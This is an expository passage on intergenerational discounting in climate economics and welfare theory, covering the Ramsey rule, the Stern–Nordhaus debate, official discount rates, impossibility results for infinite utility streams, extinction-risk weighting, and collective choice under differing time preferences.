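Greaves describes a test that the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed. Suppose we can take £1,000 from someone with £50,000 and give it to someone with £20,000, but some of the money is lost in the transfer. At η = 1, a pound is worth 2.5 times as much to the poorer person, so the transfer is worthwhile if at least £400 arrives. At η = 2, a pound is worth 6.25 times as much, so £160 is enough. A planner who discounts climate damage using Nordhaus's η of 2 should therefore be willing to lose up to 84% of the money to help the poorer person.

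The standard model treats everyone alive at a given time as equally well off. But rich countries would pay much of the cost of cutting emissions, and many of the people who benefit will be poor. Suppose a Canadian who spends $60,000 a year pays for cuts that help a farmer in Mali 75 years from now, who will spend $10,000 a year. At η = 1, a dollar is worth 6 times as much to the farmer. At η = 2, it is worth 36 times as much, and still about 12 times as much after 75 years of discounting at δ = 1.5%. In this case, a higher η strengthens the argument for cutting emissions.

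A high η raises the discount rate only if people in the future are richer. If climate change made consumption shrink by 1% a year, Nordhaus's δ and η would give r = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5%. The $1 million of damage in 100 years would then count as $1.65 million today. With Stern's δ of 0.1%, raising η from 1 to 2 would lower r from −0.9% to −1.9%.

Stern (2013) argues in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change* that many discussions of discounting go wrong partly because they give too little attention to how large the damage could be. The Ramsey rule is meant for small projects, which don't change g. A government can use it to choose between two designs for a bridge. But if a policy might determine whether the world economy grows or shrinks over the next century, the government must compare the total value of whole futures, as the Stern Review tried to do. The choice of δ and η matters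 just as much in that comparison.

The same number, η, also measures aversion to risk. A planner with a high η gives more weight to preventing futures in which climate change leaves people poor, even if those futures are unlikely. So η affects climate policy in three ways, and these effects can oppose one another. Some economists therefore prefer models with a separate number for each.

Estimates of η vary. According to Greaves, people's insurance choices suggest a value between 2 and 4. British taxes implied about 2 in the 1970s and 1.3 to 1.4 in the late 1990s, if we assume that the government wanted every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. Neither kind of evidence shows what η should be, but someone who proposes a value far outside the range of these estimates should be prepared to explain why most people are wrong about risk or inequality.

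### Ethics or market rates

Stern chose δ and η on ethical grounds, forecast g, and calculated r from all three. Economists call this the prescriptive method. Nordhaus defended the descriptive method, which sets r to the observed return on investments in the real economy. He cited returns of around 6%.

The best argument for the descriptive method is that the money could earn more elsewhere. At Stern's rate of 1.4%, it is worth spending $249,000 to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years. The same sum invested at 5.5% would grow to about $53 million, so the people we wanted to protect could repair the damage and have $52 million left over. Even a planner who cares about them as much as about us should prefer the investment, so it seems wrong to accept a climate project that returns 1.4% while other investments return 5.5%.

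This argument depends on somebody making the other investment, keeping it going for a century, and passing the proceeds to the people who suffer the damage. Greaves points out that a project returning 3% is a mistake if we would otherwise invest the money at 5.5%, but an improvement at Stern's rate if we would otherwise spend it on ourselves. We can use the market return to decide which investments to choose first, and the Ramsey rule to decide whether to invest more in total.

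Market returns are also a poor guide when prices leave out harm to other people. Suppose a coal plant earns its owners 6% a year, but its emissions cause damage worth 3% of the investment each year. The return to society is then 3%. A planner who discounts climate damage at 6% would be using a rate that is high partly because investors don't pay for that damage. Stern lists problems with market information among the main sources of error in the debate.

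Nordhaus also accused Stern of inconsistency. If the real return on capital is 4%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, then the Ramsey rule requires δ = 2.7%. If δ has to stay at 0.1%, η must be 3. Stern combines δ = 0.1% with η = 1, which implies a return of only 1.4%. He can accept that this doesn't match the market and conclude that people save too little for later generations. The mismatch would be a serious problem if the rule were meant to describe how people actually save. The main advantage of the prescriptive method is that it addresses how governments ought to weigh future damage, which a market return can't settle without some ethical premise.

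Some critics appeal to democracy for that premise. Nordhaus described the Review as taking the view of a world planner, "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". Martin Weitzman, another economist, called it paternalistic to set δ near zero when people's saving shows that they prefer the present. As with other appeals to existing preferences, it matters whether the preferences are about people's own lives or other people's.

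Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, adds that even if politicians must do what voters want, voters still have to decide how much weight future people should get, and they can't find out by consulting their own preferences. He also distinguishes between failing to help and causing harm. A country may be free to refuse famine relief to another country, but it may not cause a famine there to help its own economy. If emissions cause droughts and heatwaves, then cutting them is more like paying for damage than giving to charity, and voters' preference for keeping the money carries less weight.

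Tarsney also doubts that the growth term, ηg, is appropriate for the most important long-term harms of climate change. An extra $1,000 matters less to someone seven times as rich as we are, but her death in a heatwave isn't necessarily any less bad. One response is to give such losses a price that rises with income before discounting them. At η = 1, if the value of preventing a death rises as fast as income, the growth in its price cancels ηg, leaving only δ.

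### The surveys of economists and philosophers

*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) compares the views of 197 economists, surveyed in 2014, with those of 29 philosophers, surveyed in 2016 and 2017. All had published on discounting or had relevant expertise. They answered the same questions about the right value of r for periods of more than 100 years, its components, and the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending, and they could add comments.

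The median recommended rate was 2.4% among philosophers and 2.0% among economists, and the mean was 2.27% in both groups. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of the economists and to all but one of the philosophers who answered. Both groups recommended rates much closer to Stern's than to Nordhaus's.

*Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, an earlier version of the study by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, reports a median δ of 0% for philosophers and 0.5% for economists. Zero was the most common answer in both groups, but 64% of the philosophers gave it, compared with 25% of the economists. The philosophers' median η was higher, at 1.3 compared with 1.0. At 2% growth, the differences in δ and η nearly cancel out, and the medians give r = 2.6% for philosophers and 2.5% for economists.

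Only 15 of the 29 philosophers gave any numbers, and only 11 gave a value for r. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' recommended rates, but with only 11 philosophers' answers, a test could easily miss a difference of half a percentage point. Respondents who accepted 2% as reasonable also did not necessarily think it was the right rate.

The comments help explain why so many philosophers left the numbers blank. Several thought adding up discounted utility leaves out morally important things, such as the rights of future people. One would set η at 0 for wrongful harms, including climate change, and at 1.5 for everything else. On this view, a victim's wealth doesn't make it more acceptable to harm them. Another supported extra concern for nearer generations, fading to nothing after the first few, much as Mogensen does for kinship.

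Economists more often kept the basic method and suggested technical improvements. Some would discount damage to nature at a lower rate, because forests and clean water will become more valuable as they grow scarcer relative to other goods. Economists also gave more weight to market returns, although most thought ethics mattered too. On average, the rates they recommended were 1.2 percentage points lower than their own values of δ, η and g implied. One said he had lowered his rate to allow for uncertainty.

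Nesje and colleagues used an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's model, to work out what these views imply for the climate. The model finds the emissions path with the highest discounted utility. With the median δ and η of either group, that path limits warming to about 1.4°C by 2100. The social cost of carbon in 2020, which is the discounted value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, is $219 with the philosophers' medians and $227 with the economists'.

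The result depends on how one averages the experts. If one runs the model separately for each expert and takes the median path, warming reaches 1.8°C and the social cost of carbon falls to $112 for philosophers and $130 for economists. Three philosophers who chose δ = 0 and η = 2 support the $112 figure. They reject pure time preference, but their high η halves the price of carbon because later people are richer in the model. These results also depend on the model's updated climate science and damage estimates.

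### Why uncertainty lowers the long-run rate

Suppose a government can't decide between Stern's rate and Nordhaus's, and gives each a 50% chance of being right. The obvious compromise is the average rate, 3.45%, at which $1 million in 100 years is worth about $34,000 today. But if we average the two present values instead, $249,000 and $4,700, we get $127,000. A single rate of 2.1% would give the same result. Over longer periods, this equivalent rate falls further:

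| Years ahead | $1 at 1.4% | $1 at 5.5% | Average | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.870 | $0.585 | $0.728 | 3.2% |
| 50 | $0.499 | $0.069 | $0.284 | 2.6% |
| 100 | $0.249 | $0.005 | $0.127 | 2.1% |
| 200 | $0.062 | $0.00002 | $0.031 | 1.8% |

After 200 years, nearly all of the average value comes from the possibility that the right rate is 1.4% rather than 5.5%, so the equivalent rate moves towards 1.4%.

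Weitzman published this argument in 1998. In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging future values gives the opposite result. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to about $4 at 1.4% and about $211 at 5.5%. The average is about $108, which is what a rate of 4.8% would produce. Over longer periods, this rate rises towards 5.5%. If a project has to beat the average future value of other investments, uncertainty makes distant benefits count for less.

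When growth is uncertain, expected utility helps to decide between the two methods. An extra dollar in 100 years does the most good in futures where growth has been slow, because people are poorer, and these are the futures with a low r. Its expected value today is the average of its discounted values across the possible growth rates, as in Weitzman's method. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, though economists still disagree about the reasons and the exact conditions. One important condition is that slow growth persists. If growth varied at random from year to year, good and bad years would mostly cancel out, and the long-run rate would hardly fall.

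It is less clear that governments should treat ethical disagreement the same way. In 2001 Weitzman calculated a declining rate from the opinions of 2,160 economists, some of whom presumably differed about δ as well as growth. A planner who averages their answers gives the economists with the lowest rates most of the influence over the far future, even if few others share their moral views. This may be a reasonable way to deal with moral uncertainty, but it needs a separate defence. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Weitzman was sceptical of Stern's low rate but emphasised how unsure economists should be about the right one.

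### Official rates in the UK and the US

The UK Treasury adopted a discount rate of 3.5% in 2003 and was still using it in 2020, when the consultancy Oxera described the method in *A formula for success*. The Treasury's version of the Ramsey rule is r = δ + L + μg, where L allows for the risk of catastrophe and μ is another symbol for η. It used δ = 0.5%, L = 1%, μ = 1 and g = 2%.

The Treasury's rate falls to 3% after 30 years, to 2.5% after 75 years, and eventually to 1%. Under this schedule, £1 million of damage in 100 years counts as about £51,000, compared with £32,000 at a constant 3.5%. The £51,000 is still only about a fifth of the damage's value at Stern's rate.

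Because the rate depends on the delay, the rate a planner applies between the same two years can change as those years get closer. In 2030, a planner following the schedule would discount between 2070 and 2071 at 3%, but in 2060 they would use 3.5%. A project that passes the test in 2030 might therefore fail it in 2060, even if nobody has learned anything new.

In the US, the White House budget office sets the rates that federal agencies use to assess regulations. In its 2003 guidance, the office asked for results at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate represents how people trade present for future consumption, while 7% represents the return on private capital. At 3%, $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $52,000 today, and at 7% it is worth about $1,150. Nesje and colleagues note that when the first Trump administration recalculated the social cost of carbon, raising the rate from 3%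 to 7% cut the estimate by a factor of seven. The Environmental Protection Agency later proposed a much higher estimate of $190 per ton, using a rate that starts at 2% and declines over time.

In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the 2003 guidance and made 2% the standard rate, with lower rates for the distant future. At a constant 2%, the $1 million of damage counts as $138,000. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the new guidance and bring back the 2003 version, with its rates of 3% and 7%. In May 2025 the office also told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law required it. Assessments that leave out this value also leave climate damage out of the sum, so the discount rate has no effect on how much that damage counts.

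## Endless futures and the risk of extinction

Nobody knows which generation will be the last, so economists often model the future as endless. Let utility be a generation's well-being on a scale from 0 to 1. If policy A gives every generation 0.5 and policy B gives each 0.6, B is better for everyone. But with γ = 1 both totals are infinite, so the double sum can't rank B above A.

Averages don't solve the problem. With N generations, each can have a weight of 1/N, but that weight shrinks to zero as N grows, as Chichilnisky (1997) points out in *What Is Sustainable Development?*. B has a higher long-run average than A, but B's average would be just as high if the first million generations had nothing.

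A better method is to compare running totals. B is ahead of A after the first generation and stays ahead, so it ranks higher. Economists call this the overtaking criterion. It can't rank every pair:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running total of C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Policy D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
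| Running total of D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If the pattern continues, C is ahead after every odd generation and D after every even one, forever.

### The impossibility results

We might want a ranking of endless streams of utility to meet these conditions:

- Impartiality: swapping the utilities of any two generations gives an equally good stream.
- Strict Pareto: a stream is better if at least one generation gains and none loses.
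- Continuity: if a series of streams approaches a limit, so that the largest difference for any generation shrinks to zero, and each stream in the series is exactly as good as some fixed stream, then so is the limit.
- Numerical representation: we can give each stream a real number so that better streams have higher numbers.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied when a ranking of endless utility streams has to favour earlier periods. As Lauwers (2014) states it in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, Diamond's main result is that no complete and transitive ranking satisfies impartiality, strict Pareto and continuity together. Diamond credited this result to Menahem Yaari.

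To see why, suppose the first generation has a utility of 0, and the later ones are divided into groups of one, two, three and so on. Within each group, utilities rise in equal steps to 1, so the group of four has 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Now suppose we give the first generation the 1 from this group and move the first generation's 0 into the group, so that its members have, in order, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. We have only rearranged utilities, so by impartiality the new stream is as good as the old one. The first generation has gained 1, and four others have lost 1/4 each.

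If we use the group of a thousand instead, each member loses only 0.001. An endless future always contains a larger group, so we can make each member's loss as small as we like. By continuity, the original stream must then be as good as one in which the first generation gains 1 and nobody loses anything. This violates strict Pareto.

Continuity is the easiest condition to give up, because it is more technical than ethical and depends on how we measure the distance between streams. But in 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no numerical representation satisfies both impartiality and strict Pareto, with or without continuity. This holds even if each generation's utility can only be 0 or 1.

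Their proof uses a family of streams, one for every real number between 0 and 1. Each stream has a 1 wherever the streams below it do, and infinitely many more. Adding a single 1 to a stream must raise the number assigned to it, but the result must still be lower than the number assigned to any stream further up. So each stream must have its own gap on the number line, and the gaps can't overlap. Each gap would contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so not every stream can have its own gap.

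We could also give up on numbers and ask only for a complete ranking. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete ranking satisfies impartiality and strict Pareto. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that lets mathematicians prove an object exists without constructing it. Lauwers and William Zame later showed that nobody can write down an explicit rule for such a ranking, so a government couldn't use one.

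An incomplete ranking is more useful. If two policies have the same effects after the year 3000, we can compare their totals up to then and leave pairs like C and D unranked. Even so, there is a limit to how impartial such a ranking can be. We might think that (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) are equally good, because each pair of neighbours has merely swapped places. Lauwers shows that this conflicts with strict Pareto and stationarity:

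1. Swapping the first two utilities in (1, 0, 1, 0, …) gives (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), which must be as good as (0, 1, 0, 1, …).
2. Both of these streams start with 0. By stationarity we can delete it, so (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) is as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, …), and therefore as good as (0, 1, 0, 1, …).
3. But (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) is better than (0, 1, 0, 1, …) for the first generation and the same for all the others.

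### Chichilnisky's dictatorship of the present

A discounted sum avoids the impossibility results by giving up impartiality, but it meets the other three conditions. Earlier utility counts for more, so swapping the utilities of two generations can change the total. Koopmans preferred to treat generations alike but came to accept discounting. Lauwers quotes him as calling what discounting denies to distant generations "perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

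Chichilnisky objects that discounting makes the present a dictator. She means that whenever a discounted sum ranks one stream above another, there is some generation after which nothing that happens to anyone could reverse the ranking. Suppose policy E gives the first generation 1 and policy F gives it 0.5, and both give the next 28 generations the same. Every later generation, without end, gets 0 under E and 1 under F. At γ = 0.9, the later generations' gain under F adds up to 10 × 0.9²⁹, or about 0.47. This is less than the 0.5 that the first generation gains under E, so E ranks higher.

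A higher γ doesn't always protect later generations. In an example from Lauwers, people can harvest a forest gently forever, which gives each generation 0.25. Or they can let it grow for n generations, which get 0.1 each, and then cut it at the maximum rate for another n generations, which get 1 each. The forest is then gone, and every later generation gets 0. If we multiply each discounted sum by 1 − γ, the gentle plan scores 0.25 at any γ. Destroying the forest scores 0.30 at γ = 0.9 with n = 8, and also at γ = 0.99 with n = 80, so the more patient planner still destroys the forest, but later.

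Chichilnisky's alternative is to add a term for the distant future. Asheim and Ekeland (2014), in *Generations playing a Chichilnisky game*, use a simple version for streams that settle down to a limit. With separate generations, it is

(1 − α)(1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t u_t + α × (limit of u_t)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0.2, destroying the forest scores 0.8 × 0.30 + 0, or about 0.24, so gentle harvesting wins with 0.25. Neither the present nor the future is now a dictator, because a large enough change in either can reverse a ranking.

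But this criterion may not identify a best plan. Suppose every generation has 0.5, and one generation can give up its 0.5 so that all later ones have 0.51. At γ = 0.9, the later generations' discounted gain is only 0.09, less than the 0.5 lost, so the discounted part of the criterion counts against the sacrifice. The limit rises from 0.5 to 0.51 no matter which generation makes it. With α = 0.1, making the sacrifice 35 generations from now is better than never making it, and each further delay is better still. When the 35th generation arrives, it will apply the same criterion to its own future and put off the sacrifice again.

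Asheim and Ekeland argue that both problems also arise in Ramsey's model of saving. They therefore treat the generations as players in a game, each knowing that later ones will make their own choices. If the nation starts with little capital, it ends up saving exactly as much as it would without the extra term, under ordinary discounting. If it starts with a large natural resource, such as a forest, the term may lead it to conserve more.

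### Counting each generation by its chance of existing

Kenneth Arrow thought that the impossibility results were a strong argument for discounting later generations. Chichilnisky, Peter Hammond and Nicholas Stern reply in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (2020) that humanity will not last forever. The Sun will eventually become too hot for life on Earth, and an asteroid or a supervolcano could end human life much sooner. They propose weighting each generation only by the probability that it will exist. Sidgwick had allowed for this uncertainty, and the economists James Mirrlees, Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal developed the idea before Stern used it in his climate review.

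Let σ_t be the probability that humanity survives until generation t. That generation contributes u_t to the total if it exists and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected contribution is σ_t u_t. The expected value of the undiscounted total is therefore

Σ_t σ_t u_t

If the risk of extinction is constant, expected total utility is a discounted sum, with γ as the chance of surviving each period. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the weight on utility in 100 years is about 0.90, and humanity would survive for an average of 1/0.001, or about 1,000 years. Stern's δ of 0.1% represents a risk of this size. If we read the UK Treasury's 1% allowance for catastrophe as a risk of extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving the next century.

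This proposal also repairs Harsanyi's thought experiment, in which an observer has an equal chance of being each person. With infinitely many people, no such lottery exists. If each person's chance is zero, the chances add up to zero, and if it is any positive number, they add up to infinity. Chichilnisky and her co-authors instead give everyone the same chance on condition that their generation exists. Their main result needs these conditions:

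- Utility has an upper and a lower limit. If the risk of extinction were 10% per generation but utility grew by 20%, each term would be 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the one before, and the sum would be infinite.
- A person who never exists has a utility of 0.
- The expected number of people who will ever live is finite. If the population grew by 0.5% a year forever and the yearly risk was 0.1%, the expected number would be infinite.

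Under these conditions, every policy has a finite expected total in whatever order we add the terms, so we can rank all policies. The ranking is also time-consistent, as long as our estimates of the risk don't change.

Diamond's theorem still applies to endless streams, and Chichilnisky and colleagues' criterion doesn't satisfy impartiality as he defined it. Swapping the utilities of two generations changes the expected total if one generation is less likely to exist than the other. But in any history that eventually ends, every generation that lived counts equally, which is what most people who object to discounting want. Allowing for the chance that there won't be a 500th generation does not seem unfair to that generation.

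The weighted sum is still a dictatorship of the present by Chichilnisky's definition, but this is much less troubling when distant generations count for little only because they probably won't exist. The three economists also describe a mixed version that again adds a term for the distant future. They suggest we could interpret that term's weight as the probability that humanity never dies out.

### When a policy changes the risk

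If a government permanently halves the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.05%, for instance by building a system to deflect asteroids, humanity's expected future doubles from about 1,000 years to 2,000. If each year humanity survives adds 1 unit of utility and building the system lowers utility by 10 units now, the expected total rises from about 1,000 to 1,990.

Now suppose an economist evaluates the same system with γ fixed at 0.999. Apart from its cost, the system doesn't change utility in the years that humanity survives. The total is 1,000 without the system and 990 with it, so the economist advises against building it. Fixing γ leaves out the entire benefit, because the benefit is a change in γ. When a policy affects the risk of extinction, we have to work out the survival probabilities separately for each option.

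The 2020 paper avoids this problem by assuming that human actions have a negligible effect on the risk. That is reasonable for risks from the Sun but not for nuclear war or engineered diseases. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018), an earlier version of the argument, allowed that people might partly influence when humanity dies out. The expected total extends easily to such cases because its derivation does not require σ_t to be the same for every policy, but the conditions must then hold for each policy.

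The value of reducing the risk depends heavily on how long the reduction lasts and what happens afterwards:

| Yearly risk after the first 100 years | Expected future if the risk is 0.1% for the first 100 years | If it is 0.05% for the first 100 years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1,049 years | 49 years |
| 0.001% | 90,600 years | 95,200 years | 4,600 years |

Halving the risk for one century adds only 49 years if the danger then returns to its old level. If humanity will be much safer after this century, the same reduction adds about 95 times as much. So someone optimistic about the distant future should spend more on safety now. This argument needs evidence, though, because the whole difference comes from a guess about risks more than a century away.

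When the risk of extinction changes over time, the discount rate changes too. Plans can still stay consistent, because the risk depends on the calendar year, so the relative weights of 2200 and 2300 are the same whether we compare them today or in 2150. The Treasury's falling rates can make plans inconsistent because they depend on how far away a year is.

Even if extinction is certain, the expected population may not be finite. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. Humanity's chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1). This falls to zero, so extinction is certain, but the expected number of centuries humanity reaches is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Even with a constant population, the expected number of people is therefore infinite.

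Uncertainty about the risk can have the same effect. If the yearly risk is constant but equally likely to be any number between 0 and 0.2%, its average is 0.1%, yet the expected future is infinite. For any given risk, the expected number of years is one divided by that risk, and risks close to zero add an unlimited amount to the average of these values. If human life must also end within a billion years, the expected future falls to about 7,500 years. The proposal therefore needs some final limit, even one too distant to seem relevant to policy.

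### When a policy changes how many people live

So far, we have given each generation one utility, whatever its size. If we count people instead, a generation's weight is its chance of existing times its population. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% and population growth of 0.5%, the people alive in 100 years together count about 1.5 times as much as the people alive today, if everyone is equally well off.

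Many policies also affect how many people will live. In *Population Ethics*, Rusonik and Gilboa (2025) derive a way to rank the populations that could result. They describe a population by how many people are in each position, such as a standard of living, and assume that a planner's ranking of finite populations meets three conditions. First, the ranking is complete and transitive. Second, adding the same group of people to two populations doesn't change which is better. Third, if population A is better than population B, then for any two starting populations, adding enough copies of A to one makes it better than the other with equally many copies of B added. It follows that the planner ranks populations by the sum of everyone's utility.

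The condition about adding the same group rules out ranking populations by their average utility. Suppose the first option has one person at 1.0 and the second has two people at 0.9 each. The first has the higher average. But if ten other people live at 0.1 in either case, the averages become 0.18 and 0.23, and the second option ranks higher. It is hard to see why these ten should affect the choice, especially if they lived thousands of years ago.

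In Rusonik and Gilboa's result, the zero point matters. When we compared chores for Alice and Bob, adding 100 to all of Bob's utilities changed nothing. But if we compare 10 billion people at 0.5 with 20 billion at 0.3, the totals are 5 billion and 6 billion, so the larger population is better. If we subtract 0.2 from every utility, the totals are 3 billion and 2 billion, and the smaller population is better. The planner sets the zero by giving a position utility 0 if adding one person in that position would make the population neither better nor worse.

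The position can also include a date or a possible state of the world. Utility at a date can then be the value of a standard of living multiplied by a discount factor, and utility in a possible state can be that value multiplied by a probability. The result is therefore compatible both with weighting people by their chance of existing and with pure time preference. The planner has to decide whether a date on its own should make any difference.

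Rusonik and Gilboa think the condition about many copies best shows where adding utilities is reasonable. They don't present their result as a defence of utilitarianism. Most of us would prefer that a person live rather than die, and that someone earn $1,100 a month rather than $1,000. The condition implies that enough small pay rises would outweigh a death. Someone who rejects this can still add utilities when the stakes are less extreme.

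Adding utilities also leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a utility of 0.01 each, have a total of 10 billion, which is twice the total of 10 billion people with a utility of 0.5 each. We can avoid this by raising the zero point. If we subtract 0.1 from everyone's utility, the trillion people have a negative total. But adding a person with an original utility of 0.05 then makes the world worse, even if that person is glad to be alive.

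The choice of zero point also affects how much we should spend on preventing extinction. If people's average utility is 0.5, subtracting 0.4 from everyone reduces the value of each extra year of human history by 80%. Other philosophers reject the whole approach, because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for some particular person. On their view, we should still deflect an asteroid to save the people alive when it arrives. But they think the people who would have been born in the following thousand years lose nothing by never existing, so those lives don't strengthen the case for deflecting it.

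## Two hotel owners with different discount factors

So far, the double sum has used one discount factor for everybody, but people differ a good deal in how patient they are. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, in which 86.5% of the variation in patience was between people in the same country. If each person i has their own factor, γ_i, the double sum becomes

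W = Σ_i w_i Σ_t γ_i^t u_i(t)

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses a hotel to show how this changes the best plan. Alice and Bob own the hotel together. If they leave it as it is, each earns $3 million a year. They can also improve it in any year. In that year each earns nothing and pays $1 million, but from the next year on each earns $6 million. Alice's γ is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Both are very impatient, with yearly rates of pure time preference of 50% and 200%, which keeps the arithmetic short. Utility is income in millions of dollars, and each owner has a weight of 1.

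If they improve the hotel now, Alice loses 1 and then gains 6 × (2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 12, so she scores 11. Bob's later income is worth only 3 to him, so he scores 2. The other plans work out as follows:

| When they improve the hotel | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| After 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14 |
| After 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14 |
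| Never | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice would like to start now, and Bob would rather never start. The total is highest if they wait two years, which is neither owner's first choice.

### A joint factor that rises

Improving the hotel this year instead of next year lowers each owner's payoff by 4 this year (−1 instead of 3) and raises it by 7 next year (6 instead of −1). This is worthwhile for anyone whose discount factor γ is above 4/7 (about 0.571), which includes Alice but not Bob.

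Since the owners always receive the same income, we can add their discount factors together. A unit of income for each of them counts as 2 now, as 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 in a year, and as 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9 in two years. Dividing each of these weights by the one before gives the pair's joint factor from year to year:

| Years | Joint factor | Bob's share of the weight in the first of the two years |
|---|---|---|
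| 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 1/2 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.556 | 1/3 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.600 | 1/5 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.630 | 1/9 |
| 10 to 11 | 0.666 | 1/1,025 |

The joint factor first exceeds 4/7 between years 2 and 3, so the pair should start the work in year 2. The factor then keeps rising towards Alice's 2/3, because Bob's discounting soon leaves him with hardly any weight.

The pair's yearly discount rate is 100% between this year and next, then 80%, then 67%, and eventually about 50%. The economists Stephen Marglin and Martin Feldstein noticed in the 1960s that a society whose members discount differently has no obvious constant rate. The arithmetic is the same as when we averaged the present values at Stern's and Nordhaus's rates, but in that case a planner was unsure which rate was right, whereas the owners each know their own rate.

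### Deciding again after two years

After two years, the hotel is exactly as it was. If Alice and Bob now add up their utilities again, counting from that day and giving each owner a weight of 1, they get the same table as before and conclude again that they should wait two more years. They reach the same conclusion each time they reconsider, so they never improve the hotel, and they end up with 13.5 instead of 14.11.

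Foreseeing this doesn't help the owners, because improving the hotel now scores 13, lower than every other row in the table. Whatever they expect to do later, they prefer to put the work off today, and they will prefer to put it off again next year.

The original plan and the new calculation differ because they weight the owners differently. In the original plan, income in year 2 counts 4/9 for Alice and 1/9 for Bob, a ratio of four to one. Restarting the count resets the ratio to one to one. A single owner doesn't have this problem, because restarting multiplies all her future utilities by the same number, which doesn't change how she ranks her options.

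Economists call a chooser present-biased if it prefers a smaller reward now to a larger one later, but prefers the larger one when both are further away. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that a weighted sum is present-biased whenever at least two people with positive weights have different factors and everyone has the same yearly utility. If people's factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the joint weight on year t is 1/(1 + t), so it falls to a half after one year and a third after two. This is the hyperbolic curve that psychologists often fit to the choices of impatient individuals.

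A couple can therefore look inconsistent even though each partner is consistent. In *Consume Now or Later?*, Adams-Prassl, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) found that they could explain data on household spending by assuming that each partner discounts at a constant rate but that the two rates differ.

### Why no other formula helps

Jackson and Yariv prove that the owners can't solve the problem by combining their preferences in some way other than adding, at least if they rank plans by a smooth collective utility function. They consider people who all experience the same stream of consumption, although each may value it differently, and they impose two conditions. The first is a Pareto condition, which requires the function to rank one plan above another if everyone prefers it. The second is a strict form of time consistency that combines Koopmans's conditions of stationarity and independence.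 When everyone has a different discount factor, the only functions that meet both conditions follow a single person's preferences.

By Koopmans's theorem, such a function is a discounted sum with one constant γ. Suppose Alice and Bob choose the average of their factors, 1/2. A builder then offers them a contract that changes each owner's income by +$17,000 this year, −$72,000 next year and +$72,000 the year after. In thousands of dollars, its value is:

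| Discount factor | Value of the contract |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (Bob) | 17 − 24 + 8 = 1 |
| 1/2 (joint) | 17 − 36 + 18 = −1 |
| 2/3 (Alice) | 17 − 48 + 32 = 1 |

Bob likes the contract for its early gain and Alice for its late one, but a planner who uses the average factor turns it down. We can construct a similar contract for any γ between theirs. If γ is higher than both, say 0.8, the planner will give up $1,000 now for $1,400 next year, which both owners would refuse. If γ is lower than both, the planner will refuse an investment that both would accept. So γ has to be Alice's or Bob's, and Jackson and Yariv use a similar construction to show that the yearly utility has to be that person's too.

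A contract like this needs at least three dates. If there were only this year and next year, and both owners valued income equally, a planner could use the average of their discount factors without ever going against a preference they shared.

Stéphane Zuber reached a similar conclusion in 2011 for the case where each person has a separate stream of consumption. Hayashi and Lombardi's *Social discount rate* (2020) summarises these results as showing that a planner who respects the Pareto condition and ranks plans the same way at every date must either follow one person or belong to a society where everyone discounts at the same rate. To see why, we can let the hotel's owners divide the income between them and give them equal weights at the start. A unit of utility for Alice then counts twice as much as one for Bob after a year, four times as much after two years, and 1,024 times as much after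 ten. A planner who ranks plans the same way at every date would have to keep this ratio fixed, which is possible only if the owners' discount factors are equal.

Because the owners can divide the income, they also have a better option than any in the first table. Alice can buy Bob's half for $5 million and improve the hotel at once. Bob then scores 5, which is more than he gets from his favourite plan. Alice pays $7 million this year, including the full cost of the work, and earns $12 million in each later year, so she scores −7 + 24 = 17. This assumes that she can raise the money and that there is something to sell. People who share a climate or a public park can't buy each other out.

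### Planners in the laboratory

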